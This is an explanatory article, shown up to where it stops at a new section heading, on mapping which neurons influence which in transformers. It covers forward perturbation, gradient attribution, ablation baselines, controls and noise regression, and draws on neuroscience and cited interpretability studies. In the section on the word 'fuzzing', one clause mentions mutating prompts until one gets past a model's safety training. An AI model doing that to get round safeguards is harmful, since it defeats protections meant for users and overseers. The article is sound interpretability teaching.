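# Mapping which neurons influence which in a transformer: forward perturbation and backward attribution

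## What it means for one neuron to influence another

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and in doing so produces a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does in terms of these values. Some study which activations affect which others, such as whether a neuron in an early layer switches on another neuron ten layers later, and how strongly.

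Researchers can measure influence in two directions. In forward mapping, they change an early neuron and record everything that changes after it. In backward attribution, they pick one late neuron, or one output, and use gradients or similar rules to assign each earlier neuron a share of the credit. Both are meant to measure the same quantity, which needs a careful definition.

### The parts of a transformer

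A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position, the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in terms of this vector. The vector starts as a list of numbers the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds something to it, and after the last layer a final matrix turns it into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer added stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its opposite.

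Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes an attention weight for each position j up to and including i, multiplies the vector at j by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at i. The head uses the same matrix for every text, but its attention weights depend on the text.

The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. This is where the neurons are. A neuron u has an input weight vector w_in and an output weight vector w_out, and if x is the residual stream at that position, then

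n_u = g(x · w_in,u)

is the neuron's activation, where g is a nonlinear function. The MLP adds n_u × w_out,u to the stream, summed over all its neurons. So a neuron amounts to a single number, with one direction in the stream that it responds to and another that it writes.

Before a head or an MLP reads the stream, a normalization step rescales it. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and similar models skip the subtraction. The division matters for tracing influence because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so a neuron that writes a large amount shrinks the other contributions as the next layer reads them. Ferrando and colleagues note that treating the standard deviation as a constant turns LayerNorm into a matrix multiplication plus a constant, which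 makes the algebra much simpler. Many methods for tracing influence rely on this approximation.

MLP neurons are a natural choice of unit because the model applies g to each of them separately, which makes a neuron more likely to mean something on its own than an arbitrary coordinate of the residual stream. But a single neuron can still serve several unrelated functions, so many researchers work instead with learned features, which are directions found by a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Below, "unit" means anything inside the model that one can read and change separately, including neurons, heads and features.

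### Wiring, correlation and influence

Neuroscientists faced the problem of defining influence long before anyone studied the inner workings of language models. *Structural and Functional Brain Networks* (Park and Friston, 2013) sets out a vocabulary that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, did much to establish. It distinguishes three things that people often conflate when they use the word "connected", and each has a fairly close counterpart in a transformer.

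| Connectivity | In a brain | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Anatomical links between cells or regions | The weights that lead from one unit to another |
| Functional | Correlation between their activity | Correlation between their activations across many tokens |
| Effective | Directed influence of one on the other | Change in one when a researcher changes the other |

If neuron u is in an earlier layer than neuron v at the same token position, the direct structural link between them is the dot product of u's output weights and v's input weights, up to normalization. This measures how much the direction u writes overlaps with the direction v reads. If the neurons are at different positions, an attention head has to carry the signal, so the product also includes the head's matrix and attention weight. Two learned vectors almost never have a dot product of exactly zero, so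 nearly every neuron has a structural link to nearly every neuron in every later layer. These links alone therefore rule out little except influence from later layers to earlier ones or from later tokens to earlier ones.

Functional connectivity is a statistical relationship. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, stress that it comes "without any commitment to how that connection was caused". Effective connectivity includes a claim about the cause. They trace effective connectivity to George Gerstein and Donald Perkel's early attempts to interpret recordings from several neurons at once, when it meant the simplest circuit diagram that would explain the observed responses. They also note that coupling in the brain mostly runs both ways, which creates loops that rule out some standard methods of causal analysis. A transformer's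 pass over a given text has no loops, so in this one respect a transformer is easier to analyze than a brain.

Influence is also easier to measure in a transformer than in a brain. People who study brains with scanners usually cannot set a region's activity to a chosen value, so they estimate effective connectivity by fitting a model of the hidden neural activity to the signals they record. A researcher who has a language model's weights can read and overwrite any activation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its value from another prompt, at the same level of analysis as optogenetics, which switches living neurons on with light.

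Park and Friston emphasize that anatomy does not fix effective connectivity in the brain, which changes with the state of the system and the task. Effective connectivity in a transformer also changes, even when the weights are frozen, because the attention weights, the slope of g at the neuron's current input and the normalization all vary from prompt to prompt. The claim that neuron u drives neuron v is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts.

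### Why correlation cannot settle it

Correlations are easy to compute, and two recent projects have applied brain-imaging methods to language models almost unchanged. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on web text, in stretches of 256 to 1,024 tokens. They treated each neuron's activations across the tokens as a time series and computed the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the layer's hidden state (the residual stream), not MLP neurons. Pythia-160M has 768 of them per layer and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, enough for more than 26 million correlations in a single graph.

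A small probe given only the correlations in the graphs could predict the language model's perplexity on a text, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text. For the three smallest models, this probe explained 85 to 91% of the variance in perplexity, while probes given the activations themselves explained 39 to 43%.

All the nodes in the graph belong to one layer, and a layer's hidden state depends only on the layer before it. No coordinate feeds into any other coordinate of the same layer, whether at the same token or at another. The effective connectivity between any two nodes is therefore exactly zero by construction. The millions of correlations show only functional connectivity. Every one of them comes from shared causes upstream, so they give no information about influence between the nodes.

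Zheng and colleagues also intervened, setting the 1% of coordinates with the most and strongest correlations to zero in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. Zeroing a random 1% of coordinates lowered it by less than 1%. This is strong causal evidence that the hubs matter to the model's output, but the experiment did not measure whether one coordinate acts on any particular later unit.

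In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied independent component analysis, a standard way of splitting brain scans into groups of regions that are active together, to the MLP outputs of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Masking certain groups, typically under 2% of what they count as neurons, badly hurt performance. So far, though, the groups in the larger models have little support. Liu and colleagues derived ten template groups for each model and looked for matches in 100 new samples from each of four kinds of text. Their counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2 and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. The researchers suspect, perhaps rightly, that larger models divide the work more finely than ten components can capture.

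Park and Friston observe that two brain regions with no anatomical link can fire in step because a common source drives both. In a transformer, common sources are everywhere, since all the units in a layer at one position read from the same residual stream. Chains of connections also produce correlations. For a simple linear system with symmetrical connections, *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* (Friston, Kahan and colleagues, 2014) shows that the covariance matrix of the activity is proportional to the negative inverse of the matrix of connection strengths. The inverse of a mostly empty matrix is usually full. So if node 1 connects only to node 2, and node 2 connects only to nodes 1 and 3, nodes 1 and 3 will still correlate, and a map drawn from correlations will show a direct link between them that does not exist.

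Sources differ on how functional and structural connections relate. *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies*, a review of work on neurons grown in a dish, treats functional connections as a subset of structural ones. The single-layer graphs above are a counterexample, at least for transformers.

### An atlas made by stimulating one neuron at a time

A map of effective connectivity is easiest to see in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long whose wiring diagram is the most complete that anatomists have for any animal. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel through that wiring. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated a single neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded the activity of the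 others. They chose pulses that produced responses about as large as natural responses to odours, to avoid driving the nervous system into states it never reaches by itself.

Across 113 animals, Randi and colleagues covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a connection. They also ran a separate test for the absence of a connection, and many pairs passed neither, so the map distinguishes pairs with no effect from pairs with inconclusive results.

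The main finding was that the measured influence differs from what the anatomy predicts. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no response. Other pairs responded strongly without any direct wiring, and experiments on mutant worms traced part of this to signalling molecules that drift between cells and so don't appear in a wiring diagram. A simulation built on the wiring diagram predicted the sizes of the measured responses poorly. Predictions from the stimulation data also matched the worms' spontaneous activity better than predictions from anatomy did.

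Unlike the worm, a transformer has no drifting molecules to carry influence. All influence passes through weights that anyone with the model can inspect, so where wiring and influence disagree, the cause must be nonlinearity or context. A transformer also has almost no trial-to-trial noise, whereas most of the worm's neuron pairs gave variable responses. But the design of perturbing one source at a time, by a natural amount, and recording everything else transfers well.

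The resulting measurements form a table. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* redraws part of the worm data as a grid in which each column shows how strongly the other neurons responded when one neuron was stimulated. The equivalent for a transformer is an influence matrix, which has a column for each source (the earlier unit) and a row for each target (the later unit or output). Each cell contains the measured effect of the source on the target.

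### Total and direct effects

"Influence" can mean two things, and what goes into a cell depends on which one the researcher chooses. An intervention sets a unit to a value other than the one the model computed for it and leaves the rest of the model's machinery unchanged. When a researcher intervenes on a source and measures the effect on a target, the units between them may react to the change and pass it on. The researcher can let them react or hold them fixed.

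Write T(s, m) for the value of the target when the source has the value s and the units in between have the values m. Write M(s) for the values those in-between units take by themselves when the source is at s. If the intervention moves the source from s₀ to s₁, then

total effect = T(s₁, M(s₁)) − T(s₀, M(s₀))

direct effect = T(s₁, M(s₀)) − T(s₀, M(s₀))

The total and direct effects differ only in the first term. Everything between the source and target responds to the new value when computing the total effect, but the units in between keep their original values when computing the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the effect that passes through those units, although in a nonlinear network this remainder does not generally split neatly into one contribution per unit.

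Neuroscience uses "effective connectivity" for both direct and total effects, so it helps to specify which is meant. *Spectral dynamic causal modeling* defines it as the rate at which one region responds to another with all other variables held fixed, which is a direct effect in the limit of a small change. Randi and colleagues measured total effects in worms. All the neurons were free to respond, so each entry in their atlas sums the effects along every route from the stimulated neuron to the responding one. The pairs that passed the test were on average 2.1 synaptic steps apart by the shortest anatomical path. They call these "functional connections", while noting that they mean effective ones. They argue that a direct connection may be slow or weak while another route carries a strong, fast effect, so anyone who wants to know how activity in one place drives activity in another should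 look at the total effect. Understanding the mechanism requires the direct effects as well.

Whether an influence counts as direct also depends on which units one freezes. For two MLP neurons at the same position, the strictest definition freezes every attention head and MLP neuron between them, so the first can affect the second only through the residual stream. If one freezes fewer units, the measured influence would include some indirect routes.

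A second choice is what to use as the target. The masking experiments described earlier used the model's benchmark performance, and many other experiments on language models also use the model's output. An effect on the output shows that a unit matters somewhere downstream, but not which later units it acts on.

### One source or one target at a time

Forward mapping fills in the influence matrix by column, and backward attribution fills it in by row. To map one source forward, a researcher runs the model once unchanged, runs it again with the source changed, and subtracts the first run's activations from the second's. Every later activation is available in both runs, so a single perturbation gives that source's total effect on every target, which is one full column. Each additional source requires another run.

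A backward pass starts from one target and computes its gradient, which is the rate at which the target would change for a small change in each earlier activation. The calculation works back through the layers and reuses its intermediate results, so one pass covers all the sources for that target, giving one full row. Each further target takes another pass. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same contrast in work on which input words matter to a prediction. A gradient scores every input token for one predicted word in a single calculation, while the perturbation approach removes tokens one by one and measures the change in probability each time.

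The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 neurons at every token position. A researcher needs either 36,864 perturbed runs per position or one backward pass to find which of them raise a particular output score. One perturbed run is enough to find everything that a particular neuron affects. Neither method has an advantage for mapping which neurons affect which later neurons at a single position, about 620 million pairs, because there are as many targets as sources.

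A forward perturbation measures what happened when the source neuron's activation changed by a given amount on a given prompt. The gradient gives the slope at the current activations, so using it to estimate the effect of a sizeable change requires assuming that the slope stays constant over that change.

### The word "fuzzing"

Some people describe the forward approach as fuzzing a network. The term comes from software testing in the late 1980s, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had students feed streams of random characters to Unix programs to see which ones crashed. It now refers to any test that feeds a program masses of random or malformed input. Fuzzing the inside of a transformer would mean injecting many perturbations into its activations, at many sites and perhaps of random size and direction, and recording what changes downstream.

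"Forward fuzzing" is not an established name for this, and the analogy to software fuzzing is limited. A software fuzzer is used to find rare failures, so it can discard runs where nothing happens. An influence map has to include those runs, because a zero in a cell is also a finding.

Interpretability researchers also use "fuzzing" for other methods, none of which maps which neurons influence which. One is a test of automatically written feature descriptions, in which a judge model sees a text with certain tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. Fuzzing can also mean adding noise to a model's activations or weights to try to reveal behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden, or mutating prompts until one gets past a model's safety training.

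### A network small enough to check by hand

Three units are enough to show most of what can go wrong in either direction. Let A be the source, C the target, and B a unit between them:

B = max(0, 2A − 1)

C = 1.5A − B

A influences C by two routes. One is direct, with a weight of 1.5. The other goes through B, which connects to C with a weight of −1. B stays at zero until A passes 0.5, then rises twice as fast as A.

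Two prompts set A to different values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Contrasting prompt | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

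## How to map influence forward by perturbing neurons

In the three-unit network, A has the value 1.0 on the contrasting prompt. Raising A from 0.2 to 1.0 increases B by 1 and C by 0.2. These two increases fill A's column of the influence matrix.

The procedure for a language model is the same but involves more decisions. The researcher has to choose the text, the source's new value and how to read the targets, and needs a way to tell a specific effect from the disturbance that any change of that size would cause.

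### Choosing prompts, sources and positions

A sample of ordinary text is enough for a general map of a model. To study one ability, researchers usually use activation patching, in which they write pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect and copy activations from one to the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of pair affects which activations the method identifies. In their example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Pairing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" identifies the activations that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version identifies those that deal with the language. A neuron that has the same activation on both prompts will show no effect, however much the answer depends on it. The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that every position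 in one has a counterpart in the other.

The source is usually one neuron at one token position. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) changes neurons only at the last token of the prompt. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) instead adds a fixed amount to one neuron at every position, including those the model generates, so the result sums that neuron's influence over the whole text. Both methods are valid, but their results belong in separate entries of the influence map.

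Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to smaller ones only where the large ones show an effect. This saves many runs but will miss neurons whose effects cancel each other out.

### Choosing the new value

The choice of value can change the sign of the result. Suppose the A-B-C network receives only the two prompts, equally often. The table shows how much B and C change on each prompt when a researcher sets A in four different ways.

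| A set to | B, original prompt | B, contrasting prompt | C, original prompt | C, contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Its mean (0.6) | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Its value on the other prompt | +1 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| The best constant for C (0.267) | 0 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Zero ablation lowers C on both prompts, and mean ablation raises it on both. Both results are correct because the two methods compare A's activation with different baselines, zero and its mean.

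Zero ablation is the simplest, because it requires no data beyond the prompt. It makes sense for units that are normally off, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. But many neurons usually stay near some other value, so zero is an unusual state for them. Yavuz found an example in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their typical activation was about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 from question to question. The model depends on that steady signal, but the results don't show that the neurons carry information about a particular city.

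Mean ablation keeps a neuron's average activation and removes only the variation. But the mean may be a value the neuron rarely takes, for example if the neuron is either off or strongly on. The size of the change also varies from prompt to prompt, so *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats mean ablation as a different dose on each prompt.

Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another text, so the value is always one that the neuron takes in practice. The damage depends on which text is used. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons (coordinates of the heads' outputs) in several models. Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% with zeros and 50% with means, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random characters, random tokens or generated text.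 Setting each neuron to its most common value worked best for Mistral, leaving accuracy at 51%. Resampling was therefore the most damaging method in this experiment, though it was nearly harmless in Yavuz's. The obvious differences are that Yavuz replaced 12 neurons with values from very similar questions, while Pochinkov and colleagues replaced half of the attention neurons with values from unrelated input.

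Ablating a unit can hurt a model by removing the information the unit carried about the input, and sometimes also by inserting false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To reduce spoofing, they set the unit to the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. No other value chosen independently of the input does less damage on average, so any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled values must be spoofing. They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, so most of the typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing. The optimal constant did 33% as much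 damage as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling.

The optimal constant is less suited to an influence matrix because it is optimal only for the model's output, and each target would need its own constant. In the table, the constant 0.267 disturbs C least, but it still switches B off completely on the contrasting prompt.

The usual recommendation is to use values from a contrasting prompt when a good pair of prompts exists, because these values come from real text and test one specific difference. The copying can go either way, and a careful map includes both directions because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, they are not equivalent. Suppose a target fires only when two sources are both active, and both are active on prompt 1 and inactive on prompt 2. Copying one source's value from prompt 2 into prompt 1 switches the target off, which reveals that source's influence. Copying one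 source's value from prompt 1 into prompt 2 does nothing, because the other source is still inactive. If either source alone is enough to make the target fire, only copying from prompt 1 into prompt 2 reveals the influence.

### Noise and graded steps

When no suitable contrasting prompt exists, researchers can corrupt a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key words, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping the words for similar ones, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL. They restored the original activations of groups of adjacent MLP layers and measured how far the right answer recovered. With noise, recovery peaked sharply around layer 16, and the peak was two to five times as high as with swapped words. On sentences like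 the one about Mary and John, the two methods also flagged different attention heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend swapping words where possible.

We can also add noise directly to a source neuron, which is the closest thing to ordinary fuzzing. The result depends heavily on the size of the noise. Suppose A is at 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. B switches on only if A passes 0.5, six standard deviations away, which happens about once in a billion draws. In every other draw, B stays at zero and C moves by exactly 1.5 times the noise, so the experiment would show no effect of A on B and a slope of 1.5 on C. Patching A from 0.2 to 1.0 instead gives an average slope for C of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

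The gradient of C with respect to A at 0.2 is also 1.5. In general, adding small noise measures nearly the same thing as a gradient, and both miss thresholds a little further away. Since the noise method takes many runs instead of one backward pass, there is little reason to use it if gradients are available. We learn something new from forward perturbation when the changes are about as large as those the neuron undergoes on real text.

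Perturbing a neuron in graded steps shows where the response bends. Setting A to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 gives C values of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so C rises and then falls. A single patch to 1.0 would miss this, and so would the gradient at either end alone, which is 1.5 at 0.2 and −0.5 at 1.0.

*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) is the largest test of how often real neurons respond linearly. It shifted MLP neurons in seven models by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct next token. This took about 100 runs for each combination of neuron, prompt and token. A neuron counted as linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. In six of the models, which ranged from BERT to Llama2-70B, 92 to 97% of the sampled neurons were linear. In Qwen2.5-7B,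 only 65% were.

This result supports using gradients, but it concerns only the output. Changing one neuron among hundreds of thousands barely affects the final probabilities, and smooth functions nearly always look linear over small changes. Zhao and colleagues propose much the same explanation and note that larger models were more linear. The response of a single later neuron close to its threshold could be much less linear.

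Oddly, the measured slopes agreed with computed gradients in size (the average correlation between absolute values was 0.96) but often not in sign. Multiplying the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation fixed much of the mismatch. If the response to changing a neuron's activation is a straight line, adding a fixed amount to that activation must produce a slope with the same sign as the gradient. The most likely explanation is that the experiment pushed activations away from zero instead of always upward, in which case the disagreement is only a difference in sign convention.

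### Rerunning the model and reading the targets

In the perturbed run, a piece of code called a hook overwrites the source's activation as soon as the model computes it. The difference from the unchanged run measures the total effect of this change. Isolating a direct effect requires path patching, which lets the change reach only one chosen target.

For an MLP neuron v, the best quantity to record is z_v = x · w_in,v, the input to its nonlinearity. When a neuron is off, its output is close to zero whether the source pushed it almost to its threshold or far below it. In the small network, B's input is 2A − 1. Even the tiny noise in A that never switched B on changes this input with a slope of 2, so recording it would have revealed the connection from A to B. It would not have corrected the slope for C, which depends on B switching on.

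Output probabilities have a similar floor. Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads that earlier research had found to hurt GPT-2 small's performance on the sentences about names. When they swapped words to corrupt the prompt and measured probability, they missed one of the heads. The correct name's probability was already down to 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a harmful head had almost no room to lower it. They found both heads when they measured the difference between two logits, which has no floor.

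Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. One has passed through a nonlinear function and the other is a plain dot product with the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has two inputs to record.

The raw change in z_v is hard to compare between neurons, because a change of 0.5 is enormous for one whose input normally varies by 0.1 and trivial for one whose input varies by 5. Dividing by the standard deviation of z_v on ordinary text puts all targets on one scale:

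effect of u on v = (z_v with u changed − z_v originally) / standard deviation of z_v

To compare sources as well, the researcher can divide each entry by the size of the change in u, measured in standard deviations of u. The entry then shows how many standard deviations the target moves per standard deviation of change in the source. The undivided values are also worth keeping, because a ratio computed from a large change hides any nonlinearity in the response.

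Very small effects can disappear in rounding error. Large models usually run in a 16-bit number format. To check the effect of this, Yavuz repeated some measurements with a different batch size. The largest differences ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Running in 32-bit precision avoids most of this error but uses more memory.

### Controls, averages and the finished matrix

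Any large enough change to the residual stream will move most later neurons a little, so testing whether neuron u has a specific influence requires a control perturbation of the same size. Changing u's activation by Δ adds Δ times its output vector to the stream. The control can add a vector of the same length in a random direction, at the same layer and position, or change a different neuron in that layer by whatever amount gives the same length. Repeating the control perhaps 20 or 50 times, with a new direction or neuron each time, gives a range of effects for each target neuron, and only effects outside that range count as specific to u.

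Choosing random neurons without matching the size is a weaker control. Yavuz's 12 neurons passed it easily, but replacing their values with those from other questions showed that they carried nothing specific to the question. A study of content therefore needs this second control as well.

Averaging changes over prompts can hide a consistent effect. In the table, swapping A's values between the prompts changes C by +0.2 on one and −0.2 on the other, so the average is zero, even though raising A raises C and lowering A lowers C. Dividing each change in C by the signed change in A gives 0.25 in both cases, which averages correctly. Taking absolute values would also prevent the cancellation, but it would make excitation and inhibition look the same and turn random fluctuations into a positive effect. It is safest to store both the signed average of these ratios and the average of their absolute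 values. If the first is near zero and the second is large, the source pushes the target up on some prompts and down on others.

Repeating this process for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small, at one position in each of 100 prompts, would take about 3.7 million perturbed runs, not counting controls.

### Perturbing many neurons at once

With numbers like these, it is tempting to perturb thousands of sources together and separate their effects afterwards. In each run, the researcher adds fresh, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every source. If ε_i is the noise on source i and Δ is the resulting change in a target, then for small changes

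Δ ≈ g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_nε_n

where g_i is the slope of the target with respect to source i. A simple regression recovers each slope:

estimate of g_i = average of (ε_i × Δ) / σ²

This works because the noise on the other sources is independent of ε_i, so their terms average to zero, while ε_i² averages to σ². Adding noise is better here than overwriting the activations, because an overwritten neuron in layer 5 stops passing on changes from layer 3, while one with added noise still responds to them. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) calls adding noise a parametric intervention and overwriting a structural one.

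Even when the response is curved, the estimate with Gaussian noise converges to the gradient averaged over the noisy activations (Stein's lemma). At A = 0.2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 switches B on in about 23% of draws, and the regression gives a slope of about 1.05 for C, between the local gradient of 1.5 and the patching value of 0.25.

Sampling error is the main difficulty. With N runs, the standard error of each slope is roughly

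√((g₁² + g₂² + … + g_n²) / N)

so every other source's influence adds to the uncertainty about this one. Stronger noise doesn't help, because σ cancels out. Suppose 10,000 neurons each have a slope of 0.01 on some target. The squares add up to 1, so 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.01, as large as the slopes themselves. Perturbing the neurons one by one would also take 10,000 runs, and would measure each effect with no sampling error at all. Fitting all the slopes jointly removes the error if the response is linear, but only once there are at least as many runs as sources.

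Fewer runs are needed if only a few sources matter. Suppose ten of the 10,000 neurons have a slope of 0.1 and the rest have none. The squared slopes then add up to 0.1, and 1,000 runs bring the standard error down to 0.01. The estimates for the ten real slopes will be about ten standard errors from zero, while the largest estimate among the neurons with no effect will be around four, so the researcher can identify all ten with a tenth of the runs. Methods that assume most slopes are zero, such as the lasso, can often work with even fewer. Every run also records every target, so the researcher can estimate the whole matrix from the same runs.

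The regression also assumes that the effects of different sources add up. Zhao and colleagues tested this by shifting up to 4,096 random neurons together in BERT and Llama2-7B and predicting the change in the output from the individual slopes. For shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as they included more neurons but stayed above 0.7. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in three small models, replacing the neurons' values with those from a related question. The joint effects were typically about 80% of the sum of the individual ones. Additivity seems to be a fair approximation for small shifts and a worse one for realistic changes to neurons chosen for their importance.

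### How sparse the influences are

Whether simultaneous perturbation saves any computation depends on how many sources matter to each target. For the output, nearly all of them seem to matter. Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their slopes and found no small group that accounted for most of the total.

Individual neurons may depend on fewer sources. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, studied every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each target neuron, they scored every earlier neuron and every coordinate of the attention outputs as a possible source. The score is the squared dot product of the source's output weights and the target's input weights, multiplied by how much the source's activation varies. They kept the actual values of the highest-scoring few percent of sources, replaced the direct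 contributions of the rest with their averages, and recalculated the target's input.

With 5% of the sources kept, the recalculated input predicted when the target would be active with a score above 0.9 in most layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping a random 25% gave only 0.7 to 0.86. Knittel and Pfister also applied the masks to all neurons in all layers together, so that errors could build up through the model. The model's predictions stayed close to normal at moderate sparsity, and targeted selection lost its advantage only at around 5 to 15% in the GPT-2 models and 15 to 25% in Qwen.

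Neuron-to-neuron results like these are rare, but they cover only direct contributions. Total effects, which include indirect routes, are probably less sparse. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has more than 40,000 possible sources, so even 5% of them is over 2,000. Recovering 2,000 slopes by regression takes at least 2,000 runs, and in practice several times as many. That would be only modestly fewer than one run per source, unless far fewer sources prove to be enough under a better selection method, which Knittel and Pfister consider possible.

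### Early forward maps, 2022 to 2024

Much of today's practice goes back to causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The third repeated the second but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run.

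Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, around layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded from this that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts.

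The experiments measured effects only on the output, and the method was coarse. Restoring a single MLP layer had a negligible effect, so the MLP figure comes from restoring ten layers together. Zhang and Nanda later found that restoring several layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. The noise also had to be large, because at one standard deviation instead of three, it hardly affected the answers and left little to restore.

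Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that few researchers still corrupted prompts with noise, but the technique is still in use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it, with the same noise level of three standard deviations, to models that fill in masked tokens, and again finds that MLPs are important at the end of the subject's name. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that send each token through only some of their MLPs. That study selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, and any search through thousands of sources should take the same precaution.

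Nathan Helm-Burger, an independent researcher, tried to extend causal tracing from whole layers to single MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 of them at each position. Like Meng and colleagues, he measured effects on the output. His plots showed both narrow bands of neurons running through many layers and broad involvement within a single layer. In *Progress Report 2* (2022), he describes the calculation as slow and says he is not confident that his code is correct, so these patterns are at most suggestive.

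Helm-Burger hoped to group neurons by the contexts in which they mattered. He later added noise to such clusters, each containing about 2 to 3% of the neurons in every MLP layer, and tested the model on several topics. Its performance declined smoothly as the noise increased, but no more on the cluster's own topic than on the others. Without the other topics as a control, the smooth decline could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the clusters had specific functions.

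David Udell's *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* comes closer to an influence matrix, because it measures effects on features inside the model. Udell placed a sparse autoencoder at each layer of the residual stream. For a single prompt, he set each feature to zero in turn, recorded the signed change in every feature of the next layer, and kept the largest effects as the edges of a graph. On the text "Copyright (C", this produced chains of features that seemed to concern parentheses, words starting with C, and acronyms.

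Udell's validation tests gave mixed results. Ablating the parentheses chain on a new sentence removed all of the 42% probability the model had given to a closing parenthesis, while ablating an arbitrary chain of the same length in the same layers removed only 3 points. The acronym chain passed a similar test. The two chains for words starting with C failed, because ablating arbitrary chains reduced the model's top prediction just as much. Ablating everything except the features in a graph ruined the output, so the graphs do not describe self-sufficient circuits. Udell also scaled one feature by a range of factors and found that a feature in the next layer responded almost linearly, apart from one jump. This test covered only one pair of features, but it directly measured how one internal unit responds to graded changes in another.

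### Recent measurements between internal units

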